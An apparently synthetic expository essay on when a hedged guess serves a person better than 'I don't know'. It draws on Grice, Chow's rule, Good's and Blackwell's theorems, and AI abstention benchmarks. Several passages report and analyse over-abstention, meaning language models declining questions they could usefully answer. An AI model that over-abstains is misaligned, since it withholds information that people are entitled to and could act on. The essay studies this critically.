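# When a hedged best guess serves the person asking better than no answer

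## The options open to someone who is unsure of the answer

Someone who is unsure of the answer to a question can state a best guess as though it were certain, say something less definite, or decline to answer. The philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) gives an example of the second option in *Logic and Conversation*. A and B are planning a holiday route through France, and both know that A would like to see a friend, C, if the visit would not add too much to the journey. A asks where C lives, and B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France."

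B's reply falls short of what A needs. Grice explains this by two of the maxims, or rules, that he thinks people normally follow in conversation: be as informative as the purpose requires, and do not say things for which you lack adequate evidence. B cannot obey both, because naming a town would break the second, so B says only as much as the evidence supports. A has no reason to think B unhelpful, and so works out that B does not know the town. A now knows roughly where C lives as well as the limit of B's knowledge, whereas from "I don't know" A would have learned only the limit. The rough location is enough for A to drop the visit if the route only takes in Normandy and Brittany, and it gives A good reason to ring C and ask if the route already goes to Marseille.

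Doctors with an unclear scan face the same choice as B, and so do chatbots whose training data barely covered a topic. An everyday example that includes all the options is a party guest asking a friend, who half remembers the timetable, when the last bus leaves. A hedged answer gives some information and also shows that it is uncertain. The table lists its four forms between the bare answer and abstention.

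| Reply | What it is | What the friend might say |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | An answer with no sign of how likely it is to be right | "Ten past eleven." |
| Flagged guess | A single best answer with a stated confidence or a verbal warning | "Ten past eleven, I think. Call it 70%." |
| Range | An interval that should contain a numerical answer with a stated probability | "I'm 90% sure it's between eleven and half past." |
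| Shortlist | A set of candidates, one of which should be right with a stated probability | "Ten past or twenty-five past. I'm 90% sure it's one of those." |
| Coarser answer | A true but less specific statement | "Some time after eleven." |
| Abstention | No answer to the question, with or without a reason | "I don't know." |

Both parts of the definition of a hedge matter. "It could be any time, you'd better check" expresses uncertainty but gives no information, so it is an abstention. The coarser answer gives information but contains no number or warning, so the guest has to infer the friend's uncertainty, as A inferred B's. That inference works only if the guest plainly wanted a more precise answer. If someone had asked whether the buses run past eleven, the same words would be a complete answer and would not suggest any uncertainty.

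### Confidence, coverage and the alternatives to asking

A stated confidence is useful only if it is related to how often the answers are right. *Calibration* is the agreement between the two. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. If a perfectly calibrated model states 75% confidence in each of a batch of answers, three quarters of them are right.

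Calibration alone can be nearly useless. Suppose two advisers each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. The first attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer. The second attaches 90% to fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other fifty, of which 15 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first adviser's client knows only that four answers in ten are wrong, not which ones, while the second's client knows where to be careful. Only the second adviser shows *discrimination*, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

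Discrimination also makes abstaining a workable policy. In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the second adviser answers fifty questions and abstains on fifty. *Coverage*, the share of questions that the system answers, falls from 100% to 50%, and the share of given answers that are right rises from 60% to 90%. Abstaining withholds 15 right answers along with 35 wrong ones. The first adviser cannot trade coverage for accuracy in this way, because any threshold lets through all of its answers or none.

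Whether the trade is good depends on what right and wrong answers are worth to the client. The second adviser could also have given all hundred answers and stated a confidence for each. A 30% guess is useful to someone deciding which drawer to search first, but of very little use to someone about to swallow a pill.

*Over-abstention* means declining to answer when some available answer would have left the person asking better off. Suppose the friend at the party doesn't know exactly when the last bus leaves but is certain that it never leaves before eleven, and says only "I don't know." The guest plays safe and pays £25 for a taxi at half past ten. "Some time after eleven" would have saved the money. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues of abstention in large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), uses the term for unnecessary abstention.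 One measure it lists is the share of questions that a system should have answered but did not. This measure requires every question to be labelled "answer" or "abstain", so it can miss a case like this one, in which the friend could not have given the exact time but could have said that the bus leaves after eleven.

The value of a hedged guess depends on the asker's *outside option*, meaning what they can do without the answer: decide on what they already know, look elsewhere, or wait. A walker at a fork in the road with no map has a 50% chance of picking the right branch. If a well-calibrated stranger is 70% sure that it is the left one, following that guess raises the chance to 70%. If the walker has a phone that will show the route in ten seconds, the same guess adds almost nothing. It does harm if the walker trusts it instead of checking the phone, and "I don't know" would then have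 been a better reply.

### Abstaining is different from refusing

Research on AI often uses "abstention" both for declining to answer for lack of knowledge and for declining because an answer might do harm. Wen and colleagues, for example, define it as "the refusal to answer a query" and include replies that decline to avoid harm. More recent work separates the two. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, distinguish requests that lie beyond a model's knowledge from requests that break a norm, such as a request for private information. The two can look alike in their test prompts, where a pair may both ask how to find somebody's phone number, but one names a person who does not exist and the other names a real and sensitive target. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large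 Language Models*, also distinguish "epistemic abstention" from "safety refusal", and note that a safety refusal can occur even when the model is capable of complying.

Abstention, as an alternative to a hedged answer, means declining to answer for lack of knowledge rather than because the answer could do harm. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the person would answer if they became certain. A pharmacist who does not know whether two drugs interact will say so, look it up, and then answer. A pharmacist who declines to tell a stranger the lethal dose of a drug may already know it, and more certainty would change nothing. Only the first pharmacist has to choose between a hedge and silence because of uncertainty. The second has to decide whether answering would do harm, and a well-judged confidence level does not help with that.

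Grice had already drawn this distinction in human conversation. A speaker who says "my lips are sealed" is unwilling to go on, while B in the French example is unable to, and listeners care which it is. In another example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy, and mentions only the pupil's good English and regular attendance. The reader knows that the teacher must be familiar with the pupil's work in philosophy, and concludes that the teacher thinks badly of it. When someone abstains without giving a reason, the listener has to guess the reason and may guess wrong.

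Hedged replies cause a further muddle over words, because people who test AI systems often have to decide whether a hedge counts as an answer or as an abstention. They do not agree:

- Wen and colleagues treat "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention.
- Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of 1,000 short factual questions, instruct their grader to mark a guess right or wrong however much doubt surrounds it. A shortlist with no favourite goes down as "not attempted", alongside "I don't know".
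- *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses the name "hedging rate" for the share of questions that a model did not attempt.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses the broadest definition of abstention, which includes caveats and partial answers. In one of its examples, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog on a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight. The reply "That would be 50 mg for a 10 kg dog; what does yours weigh?" gives the owner nearly all the information needed, yet could still count as abstaining under that definition. How hedged answers are classified can also change how models rank. In *ABISS* (2026), a test of systems that turn questions into database queries, the model Qwen3.5 drops from second place to eighth if hedged answers count as wrong.

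### Why the person asking is the measure

These disputes are hard to settle by looking at the answerer alone, because its record is easy to improve in ways that help nobody. OpenAI's 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Counting right answers instead rewards wild guesses, which can raise the count but never lower it.

Accuracy on the questions a system chose to answer does not show how many it left unanswered. In the 2025 results of Haas and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right on 53.8% of the questions it attempted and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 54.1%, but GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 35.5%. Per thousand questions, GPT-5 gave about 509 right answers and 437 wrong ones, while Claude Opus 4 gave about 192 right and 163 wrong. GPT-5 would be much more useful in a pub quiz with no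 penalty for errors. But someone who acts on every answer, and loses twice as much from a wrong one as they gain from a right one, would do better to consult neither model, and would lose more with GPT-5 than with Claude Opus 4.

A model's willingness to answer is easy to change. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of the same test, and in August 2026 it added an instruction describing the test as a guessing game with no penalty for errors, in which an uncertain guess is far more useful than "I don't know". According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions without such an instruction and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Across the models that Epoch AI tested again, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. Only the stated value of a guess had changed, not the questions or the models, which suggests that much of the earlier declining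 reflected a policy about when to answer and did not directly measure what the models knew.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), another test of factual knowledge, is based on the assumption that users prefer no answer to a wrong one. Its index scores a wrong guess below an abstention, which is meant to bring the score closer to a model's usefulness in practice. The instruction is based on the opposite assumption. Both can be right, because they describe different people, or the same person on different days. How bad a wrong answer is depends on what someone, usually the person who asked, does with it.

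The answerer often does not know the asker's circumstances. "Information, like money, is often given without the giver's knowing" what the recipient will use it for, as Grice remarks. The friend at the party can see whether the guest has the fare for a taxi, but a chatbot usually cannot. An answer with a stated confidence lets the guest weigh the risk using facts only the guest has, such as whether a taxi is an option and how early they must get up. Declining to answer makes that decision for the guest. But the hedge has this advantage only if the stated confidence is roughly right and the guest takes the "70%" into account before setting off for the ten past eleven.

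## Comparing silence, a bare answer and a hedge

Leave hedges aside at first, so that someone who is unsure can only give a bare answer or abstain. Measure each outcome by its worth to the person asking, and score silence as 0, a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as −*L*. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

points. That beats silence whenever *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). When a wrong answer costs nothing, as in a pub quiz, any guess is better than none. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the threshold is 50%. At twice as much it is 67%, a level that neither GPT-5 nor Claude Opus 4 reached on the questions they attempted. At nine times as much it is 90%.

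C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1957 for machines that recognise characters, and returned to it in a 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Chow's version uses penalties instead of points: 0 for a right reading, 1 for a wrong one, and *c* for rejecting the character (perhaps by passing it to a clerk). The machine should name its most likely candidate if that candidate's probability is above 1 − *c*, and otherwise reject. If *c* is 0.2, the threshold is 80%, which corresponds to an *L* of 4. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends the rule to any penalties that are higher for an error than for a rejection, and higher for a rejection than for a right answer.

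The rule only requires the machine to determine whether each case's probability is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 88% or above 96%, because the machine answers either way. Putting each case on the correct side of the threshold is still hard. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Chow's rule gives the best possible result only if the probabilities are known exactly, which never happens in practice.

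In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Qwen3-14B with a scoring rule based on a threshold *τ*. A right answer scored 1 − *τ*, a wrong one lost *τ*, and "I don't know" scored 0, so answering has a positive expected score only when *p* is above *τ*. At a threshold of 0.85, one wrong answer cancels more than five right ones. One system released an answer only if the model's own calibrated confidence in it passed the threshold, while another used a separately trained component to judge the answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the system with the trained component answered 30.9% of questions, against 20.2% for the one using the model's confidence, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, against 23.0%. Both systems were then tested on a different set of questions, NQ-Open, without recalibration. The trained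 component again did better than the model's own confidence, but it scored below 0, which shows that a system that misjudges *p* can do worse than one that never answers.

### Adding a hedged answer

When a model can hedge, there are five possible outcomes. OpenAI ranked them in May 2024 in the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version dated 27 October, keeps this ranking. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. One of the five values, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is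 uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That principle does not rank the five outcomes, so the ranking is worth examining separately.

The ranking is plausible, but it is not enough to decide when to hedge, because someone choosing a reply does not yet know which outcome will follow. A hedged answer leads to the second-best outcome if it is right and the second-worst if it is wrong, and silence ranks between the two. Whether a hedged answer is worth the risk depends on how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking does not show.

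Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −0.3 and −2. The average payoffs are then:

- for a bare answer, *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2
- for a hedged answer, 0.7*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.3
- for silence, 0.

On average, the hedge scores higher than silence when the probability that the answer is right is above 0.30, and the bare answer scores higher than the hedge above 0.85. A system that can only give a bare answer or abstain has to stay silent up to 0.67. Between 0.30 and 0.67, it loses the points a hedge would have earned because it over-abstains. At a probability of 0.6, for example, the hedge earns 0.3 points on average and silence earns nothing.

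The total gain from hedging depends on how often the system is unsure. If its probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across 1,000 questions, it earns about 167 points when it can only stay silent or give a bare answer, and about 268 when it can also hedge. Around 67 of the extra points come from questions on which it used to stay silent. The other 34 come from questions with probabilities between 0.67 and 0.85, where a hedge is safer than the bare answer it used to give.

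Other payoffs fit OpenAI's ranking equally well and lead to quite different policies:

| Payoffs, from best outcome to worst | Stay silent | Hedge | Give a bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.7, 0, −0.3, −2 | below 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.85 | above 0.85 |
| 1, 0.4, 0, −1, −2 | below 0.67 | never | above 0.67 |
| 1, 0.1, 0, −0.9, −20 | below 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.955 | above 0.955 |

A hedge can be the best choice only if it keeps a larger share of the gain from a right answer than of the loss from a wrong one. In the top row it keeps 70% of the gain and only 15% of the loss. In the middle row it keeps 40% of the gain and 50% of the loss, so it is not the best choice at any probability. The bottom row might describe a question about a dangerous drug, where even a hedged mistake does nearly as much harm as a right answer does good. Silence at 85% confidence is the right choice in the bottom row but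 is over-abstaining in the top row.

The worked examples in the 2025 Spec also show that how the ranking applies depends on the circumstances. If a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin" (a string of 32 characters that a program computes from the word), the model should reply that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. OpenAI marks a wrong hash introduced by "I believe" as a violation. A guess at a hash is almost certain to be wrong, so hedging doesn't make it useful. For a difficult competition problem in mathematics, a flawed solution with a warning about a doubtful assumption gets the same grade, "minor issues", as an admission that several attempts have failed. In this case a hedged wrong answer is no worse than no answer, perhaps because a student can check the assumption and learn something from the attempt.

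### Letting the person asking decide

The payoffs of 0.7 and −0.3 are arbitrary. The actual value of a hedged answer depends on what the listener does next.

Suppose a guest leaving a party late at night does not know whether the last bus is still running. Taking a taxi now would cost £20. Waiting costs nothing if the bus comes, but if it doesn't, the guest will be stranded and getting home will cost £60. The guest thinks the bus has a 50% chance of coming and asks a friend whether it will.

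If the chance of a bus is *q*, waiting costs 60(1 − *q*) pounds on average, which is less than the £20 taxi fare when *q* is above two thirds. Suppose the friend is well calibrated and the guest adopts any percentage the friend states. The table shows what happens after each reply.

| Friend's reply | What the guest does | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Takes the taxi | £20 |
| "90% sure it's coming" | Waits | £6 |
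| "70% sure it's coming" | Waits | £18 |
| "60% sure it's coming" | Takes the taxi | £20 |
| "Yes", when the friend is 60% sure | Waits | £24 |

If the friend is 90% sure, saying so saves the guest £14 compared with silence. A bare "yes" would save just as much, because the guest would wait for the bus after either answer. If the friend is 60% sure, the hedge saves nothing, because the guest would take the taxi with or without it. A bare "yes" would then cost the guest £4 more than "I don't know", because the guest would wait for the bus when the odds don't justify it.

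A hedge helps the guest only if it can change what the guest does, and which hedges can do that depends on what the guest already believes. Another guest who faces the same costs, but starts out thinking there is an 80% chance that the bus will come, would wait if the friend said nothing. Hearing "60%" would lead that guest to take the taxi instead and save £4, while hearing "90%" would change nothing.

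OpenAI's 2025 Spec uses a similar test. As a rule of thumb, the model should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect the user's behaviour. To apply the test, an adviser has to know what the user already believes and what they stand to lose.

### Good's theorem on free information

In the bus example, a calibrated percentage sometimes helped the guest and never left the guest worse off on average than silence. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general. Someone who can get free information before making a decision, and will use it rationally, does at least as well on average by getting it first as by deciding straight away.

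Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose a gambler knows only that the champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning on that evidence and a different one on fuller evidence. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, as one view holds, both figures are equally correct. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet using the second. Good answered that doing so leads to better decisions by the gambler's own standards.

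The proof is short. Suppose the guest can choose among several acts, and the friend can give several different reports. For each act *j* and report *k*, multiply the probability of hearing the report by the expected utility of the act once the guest has heard it. (Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person deciding.) Call the product *f*(*j*, *k*). By the ordinary rules of probability, adding up *f*(*j*, *k*) over all the reports gives the expected utility of the act before any report arrives. So the two ways of deciding are worth:

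- deciding now: max over *j* of [ sum over *k* of *f*(*j*, *k*) ]
- listening first: sum over *k* of [ max over *j* of *f*(*j*, *k*) ].

Someone who decides now has to pick one act for all possible reports, while someone who listens first can pick the best act for each. The best act for a report is at least as good as any fixed act, so each term in the second sum is at least as large as the matching term in the first. The totals are equal only if a single act is best after every possible report, in which case the information could not have changed the decision.

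For example, on a third of nights the friend has seen a recent timetable and is 90% sure that the bus will come. On another third the friend half remembers an old one and is 60% sure. On the remaining third the friend knows that the route is closed, so the chance is zero. These chances average 50%, which matches what the guest believes beforehand. A guest who decides without listening does best to take the taxi every time, at £20 a night. A guest who listens waits for the bus on the 90% nights, at an average cost of £6, and takes the taxi on the others, for an overall average of £15.33 a night.

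Others had found the result before Good. According to Torsell, Frank Ramsey proved a version of it in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved it independently in 1954. Hosiasson illustrated how probability guides action with a case much like the bus example. A photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, and the pictures will come out only if the weather is fine.

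The theorem is about what to expect on average, before the report arrives. On one in ten of the nights when the friend says "90%", the bus doesn't come, and the guest who waited is £40 worse off than if the friend had kept quiet. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* also sets out conditions for the theorem. Getting the information must not spoil the thing in question. In a film comedy that Skyrms cites, Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. The decision-maker must also respond properly to what they learn. Skyrms imagines a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusions from the evidence and then picks the worst available act. A guest who hears "60%" and takes it as a yes breaks the same condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

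Good's original proof is about learning a definite fact, but a hedge of "70%" leaves the guest unsure about the bus. Skyrms describes an extension by Paul Graves that covers this case. It is enough that the guest now expects the coming change of mind to be trustworthy. This means that the guest's present probability for the bus, conditional on ending up 70% confident after talking to the friend, must also be 70%. When the guest simply adopts the friend's figure, this means expecting the friend to be calibrated. Good's theorem therefore supports hedging only as far as the guest's trust is justified. If the friend says "90%" on nights when the bus comes only 60% of the time, the guest will wait at an average cost of £24 and would have been better off with silence.

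### Blackwell's ordering of information sources

Good's theorem compares some information with none. A friend who will say something must still choose how to say it, which requires comparing one source of information with another. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) adopted a strict definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One source is more informative than another if everybody can do at least as well with it, whatever decision they face and whatever they would lose from a mistake.

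Blackwell's theorem lets us compare two sources without checking every possible decision. One source is more informative than another, in this sense, exactly when you can produce the second from the first by throwing away detail or adding random noise, which economists call *garbling*. For example, a friend who has a percentage in mind can always turn it into a plain yes or no, but someone who hears only the "yes" can't work back to the percentage.

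Suppose the friend follows one of four fixed habits across the three kinds of night, and the guest knows which. The guest can then draw sensible conclusions from silence as well as from speech. The table gives the guest's average cost per night under each habit, first with the £20 taxi and then with a £40 one.

| Friend's habit | Taxi costs £20 | Taxi costs £40 |
|---|---|---|
| Always silent | £20.00 | £30.00 |
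| "Yes" when 90% sure, otherwise silent | £15.33 | £28.67 |
| Always a bare best guess, yes or no | £16.67 | £23.33 |
| Always states the percentage | £15.33 | £23.33 |

Stating the percentage is at least as good as every other habit in both columns. Blackwell's theorem guarantees this for any taxi fare, because every other habit is a garbling of the percentage. The friend who stays silent below 90% says nothing both on the 60% nights and on the nights when no bus can come, so a guest who hears nothing can only conclude that the chance is 30%. The friend who always guesses says "yes" on both the 90% nights and the 60% nights, so "yes" means a 75% chance.

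Neither of the two middle rows is better in every case. With a £20 taxi, the cautious friend is the better adviser, because the decision depends on whether the chance of a bus is 90% or 60%. With a £40 taxi, the friend who always guesses is better, because waiting is worthwhile at any chance above one third and only that friend reveals whether there is a real chance of a bus. The dispute over whether a system should abstain when in doubt or give its best guess therefore has no general answer, because the better choice depends on the user.

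For the guest with the £20 taxi, the table shows the cautious friend doing exactly as well as the one who states percentages. If an adviser knows the listener's threshold, staying silent at the right times leads to the same decision as giving the full figure, in fewer words. The percentage is more useful when the adviser doesn't know the threshold, or when people with different thresholds will hear the same reply.

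QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives another test: the more informative source leaves the listener's probabilities more spread out around the same average. The percentages leave the guest at 90%, 60% or 0%, while permanent silence leaves the guest at 50% every night. This is why, of two calibrated advisers with the same record, one whose confidence varies between answers is more informative than one who is equally confident in every answer. But many pairs of sources, like the two middle rows, can't be ranked because neither is a garbling of the other, so the choice between them depends on the stakes.

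### Who should judge the cost of a mistake?

Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have argued about a similar case, in which the adviser who does not know the stakes is a scientist rather than a friend. Richard Rudner opened the argument in 1953 with *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient requires far more confidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Since the seriousness of a mistake is partly an ethical matter, Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work.

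Rudner's argument is Chow's rule in another form. Anyone who gives a bare answer has passed a threshold of confidence that depends on *L*, how bad it would be to be wrong. The friend who says "yes" when 60% sure has in effect decided how much it matters if the guest ends up stranded.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Jeffrey preferred this because people will use the same hypothesis in many different decisions, and a mistake will do far more harm in some than in others. No single standard for accepting the hypothesis could therefore suit them all. With the two taxi fares, for example, a friend who says "60%" serves both guests, while either "yes" or silence would let one of them down.

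Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 60%. The scientist must still make a value judgement, now about whether the evidence for that figure is sufficient. One answer to Rudner is that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. The friend can be 60% sure of the bus without first concluding "I am 60% sure". This seems right, but the friend still has to decide when to stop thinking and answer. Whether to spend another minute trying to remember the timetable depends on what that minute is worth to the guest.

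Katie Steele revived Rudner's conclusion in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) by looking at how advisers report their beliefs. Those beliefs may be vague or complicated, but advisers have to express them in a form their audience can use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses a scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. An adviser whose confidence is close to 66% has to decide whether to say "likely", and Steele argues that such choices involve judgements about which mistake would be worse.

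The bus example supports Steele's point and gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the friend can't decide between 60% and 70% but has to name one. With the £20 taxi, saying "70%" when 60% was right makes the guest wait and costs £4 on average. Saying "60%" when 70% was right makes the guest take the taxi and costs £2 on average. If the two figures seem equally apt, the friend should say "60%", only because that mistake costs the guest less. With the £40 taxi, the guest waits in either case, so the choice doesn't matter. Choosing the percentage therefore still involves a value judgement, but it makes a difference of a few pounds to one of the guests, compared with the £14 lost when the friend is 90% sure and says nothing.

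Gregor Betz, in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), argues that advisers can avoid even this by making their uncertainty explicit and weakening a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. They then have no delicate judgement left to make about how bad an error would be. The friend who is torn between two figures could say "somewhere between 60 and 70%". That is all the guest with the £40 taxi needs to know. The guest with the £20 taxi is still unsure, because the threshold of 67% falls inside the range, but it is then the guest who decides whether to risk it.

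Betz's remedy removes information with each step towards safety. "Somewhere between 10 and 95%" is very hard to fault but would help neither guest. An adviser who insists on near certainty about the range may give a reply as useless as silence. Somebody has to decide when a claim is safe enough, so Steele seems right that advisers cannot hand over every judgement about how much an error would matter. Jeffrey and Betz are right that advisers can hand over most of these judgements, because a stated probability or range lets people with different stakes act differently on the same advice.

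Chatbots do not usually give people that opportunity unprompted. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI tells its models to use everyday phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. Such phrases are natural and often sufficient, as "I think the bus is still running" is for the guest who would otherwise pay £40. But the guest with the £20 taxi will have to ask whether "I think" means more or less than 67%.

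## When silence is the better choice

Good's theorem assumes that information costs nothing, that the listener uses it properly, and that it changes nothing except what the listener believes. Advice often breaks one of these conditions, and silence can then be better for the person asking. Suppose the guest at the party can also pay £5 to ring the bus company's night line and learn for certain whether the last bus is running. A guest who rings will wait if the bus is coming and take the £20 taxi if it isn't, so ringing costs 5 + 20(1 − *q*) pounds on average, where *q* is the chance of a bus.

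| Chance of a bus | Taxi now | Wait | Ring first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £20 | £60 | £25 |
| 50% | £20 | £30 | £15 |
| 60% | £20 | £24 | £13 |
| 70% | £20 | £18 | £11 |
| 90% | £20 | £6 | £7 |

Ringing is the cheapest choice when the chance is between 25% and 87.5%. Below 25%, the guest should take the taxi at once, and above 87.5%, the guest should wait.

### Hedges that people misread

The guest starts out at 50%, so after "I don't know" the guest rings. If the true chance is 70%, this costs £11 on average. Suppose instead the friend says "probably" and the guest hears "yes". The guest then waits, which costs £18 on average, so the misread hedge costs £7 more than silence.

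A guest who understood the 70% correctly would have rung anyway, so hedging could not help at that level. At 90% it helps, because waiting costs £6 and ringing costs £7. By hedging, the friend gains £1 on a 90% night but loses £7 on a 70% night if the guest misreads the hedge. If the two kinds of night are equally common, hedging is worthwhile only when fewer than one guest in seven takes "70%" for a yes.

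The harm from misreading a hedge depends on how good an alternative the listener gives up. Here, the mistake is harmful because the guest could have used the phone instead. Without the phone, a guest facing a 70% chance should wait, and would make the same choice after misreading the hedge as "yes".

According to Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, Good's argument assumes you are certain you will update your beliefs by the standard rule of probability. If you are unsure, you can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. A guest who knows they tend to hear "probably" as "yes" late at night has a good reason to ask the friend not to guess.

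Much of this counts against the word "probably", not against hedging in general. "About 70%, so ring before you rely on it" gives the guest both the figure and what to do about it. A guest who follows that advice pays £11, the same as after silence. A guest who hears only "I don't know" may forget about the night line and pay £20 for the taxi, a mistake the longer reply prevents. But if the friend is sure that the guest will ring, even perfect wording gains nothing at probabilities between 25% and 87.5%, and a bare "I don't know" is safer.

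### The cost of attention

As before, the friend is 90% sure of the bus on a third of nights, 60% sure on another third, and certain on the rest that it won't come. With the night line available, a guest whose friend always says nothing pays £15 a night on average. A guest who hears the percentage waits, rings or takes the taxi accordingly, and pays an average of £13. The friend's information is now worth £2 a night, down from £4.67 when the guest had no phone. If listening to the friend and working out what to do takes more than £2 worth of time and trouble, the guest is better off with silence.

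In general, a hedge is worth giving only if

expected cost of deciding without it − expected cost of deciding with it > cost of reading, weighing and checking it.

Good's theorem guarantees that the left-hand side is never negative. It does not guarantee that it is larger than the right-hand side.

Understanding an answer can take a great deal of effort. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a doctor explaining their contribution to the study of ulcers to a patient who has to choose between two doctors. The explanation would be very valuable to a patient who already understood it. But following it might take four years of medical training, and it is worth nothing to a patient who would need that training first.

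A caveat can also displace more useful information, because people can take in only so much. In one model in *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman has *N* facts about a product and the buyer can take in only *k* of them. The salesman reports the *k* most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those. An honest adviser would pick the facts most likely to change the decision, but faces the same limit. If a patient will read only two warnings about a drug, a note that the leaflet "may not reflect the latest research" could take the place of the warning about alcohol.

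Checking takes time too. Suppose that finding an answer from scratch takes 30 minutes, while checking a suggested answer takes 6 and always catches a mistake. A suggestion with probability *p* of being right saves 30*p* minutes on average, so it is worth checking only if *p* is above 20%. A guess with a 5% chance of being right would take 6 minutes to check and save only 1.5 on average. The threshold is low because checking keeps the person from acting on a wrong answer, so a bad guess wastes only time.

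An answerer can often save readers time without staying silent. They can state their confidence briefly, so that readers can skip a guess that is only 5% likely to be right, or show details only on request. Suppose 1,000 people read a bus time on a website, and a note about its reliability takes up ten pence worth of each reader's time. If the note saves 20 of them £4 each, it uses £100 of readers' time to save £80. If the note is behind a link that 50 people open, including those 20, it uses £5 of their time for the same saving. But a reader who assumes the bus time is certain has no reason to open the link. A visible "not confirmed" next to the bus time would give them one, and would take less time to read than the full note.

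### Hedges that end the search

A guest can understand "70%" perfectly and still not ring. Before the friend spoke, the guest was looking for someone who knew about the bus. Now that the guest has an answer of sorts, they stop looking and think only about whether to wait or take the taxi. Since 70% is above two thirds, the guest waits, and loses the same £7 as the guest who heard "yes".

Ending the search can also be right for the guest but bad for others. Suppose a second guest wants the same bus and will hear whatever the first one finds out. At 90%, the first guest saves £1 on average by waiting instead of ringing. If both wait, they pay an average of £12 between them. If the first guest had rung and shared the answer, they would have paid an average of £9: £5 for the call, plus £2 each for separate taxis, which they need one night in ten. Had the friend said "I don't know", the first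 guest would have rung, and the two together would have been £3 better off on average.

The friend can avoid most of this by naming the better source first: "Ring the night line. If nobody picks up, I'd say 70%." If nobody does, a guest who still believes 50% takes the taxi for £20, while one who has heard "70%" waits at an average cost of £18. The guess is worth adding if the line fails often enough for this saving to outweigh the loss from guests who remember the 70% and never ring. When the night line is quick and nearly always works, the friend should give its number and leave out the guess.

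### What a listener can learn from silence

Silence leaves the guest's estimate at 50% only if the friend would stay silent on every kind of night. If the guest knows that the cautious friend speaks only when 90% sure, silence lowers the estimate to 30%. The guest then rings, because at 30% ringing costs £19 and the taxi £20. Over all three kinds of night, this guest pays £14.67 on average, compared with £15 if the friend never speaks and £13 if the friend always states the percentage.

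The same reasoning applies to a smoke alarm. It is silent on most nights, and people sleep well because they know what would set it off. In the right conditions, an adviser who speaks only above a threshold can likewise inform people by staying silent, without taking up their time.

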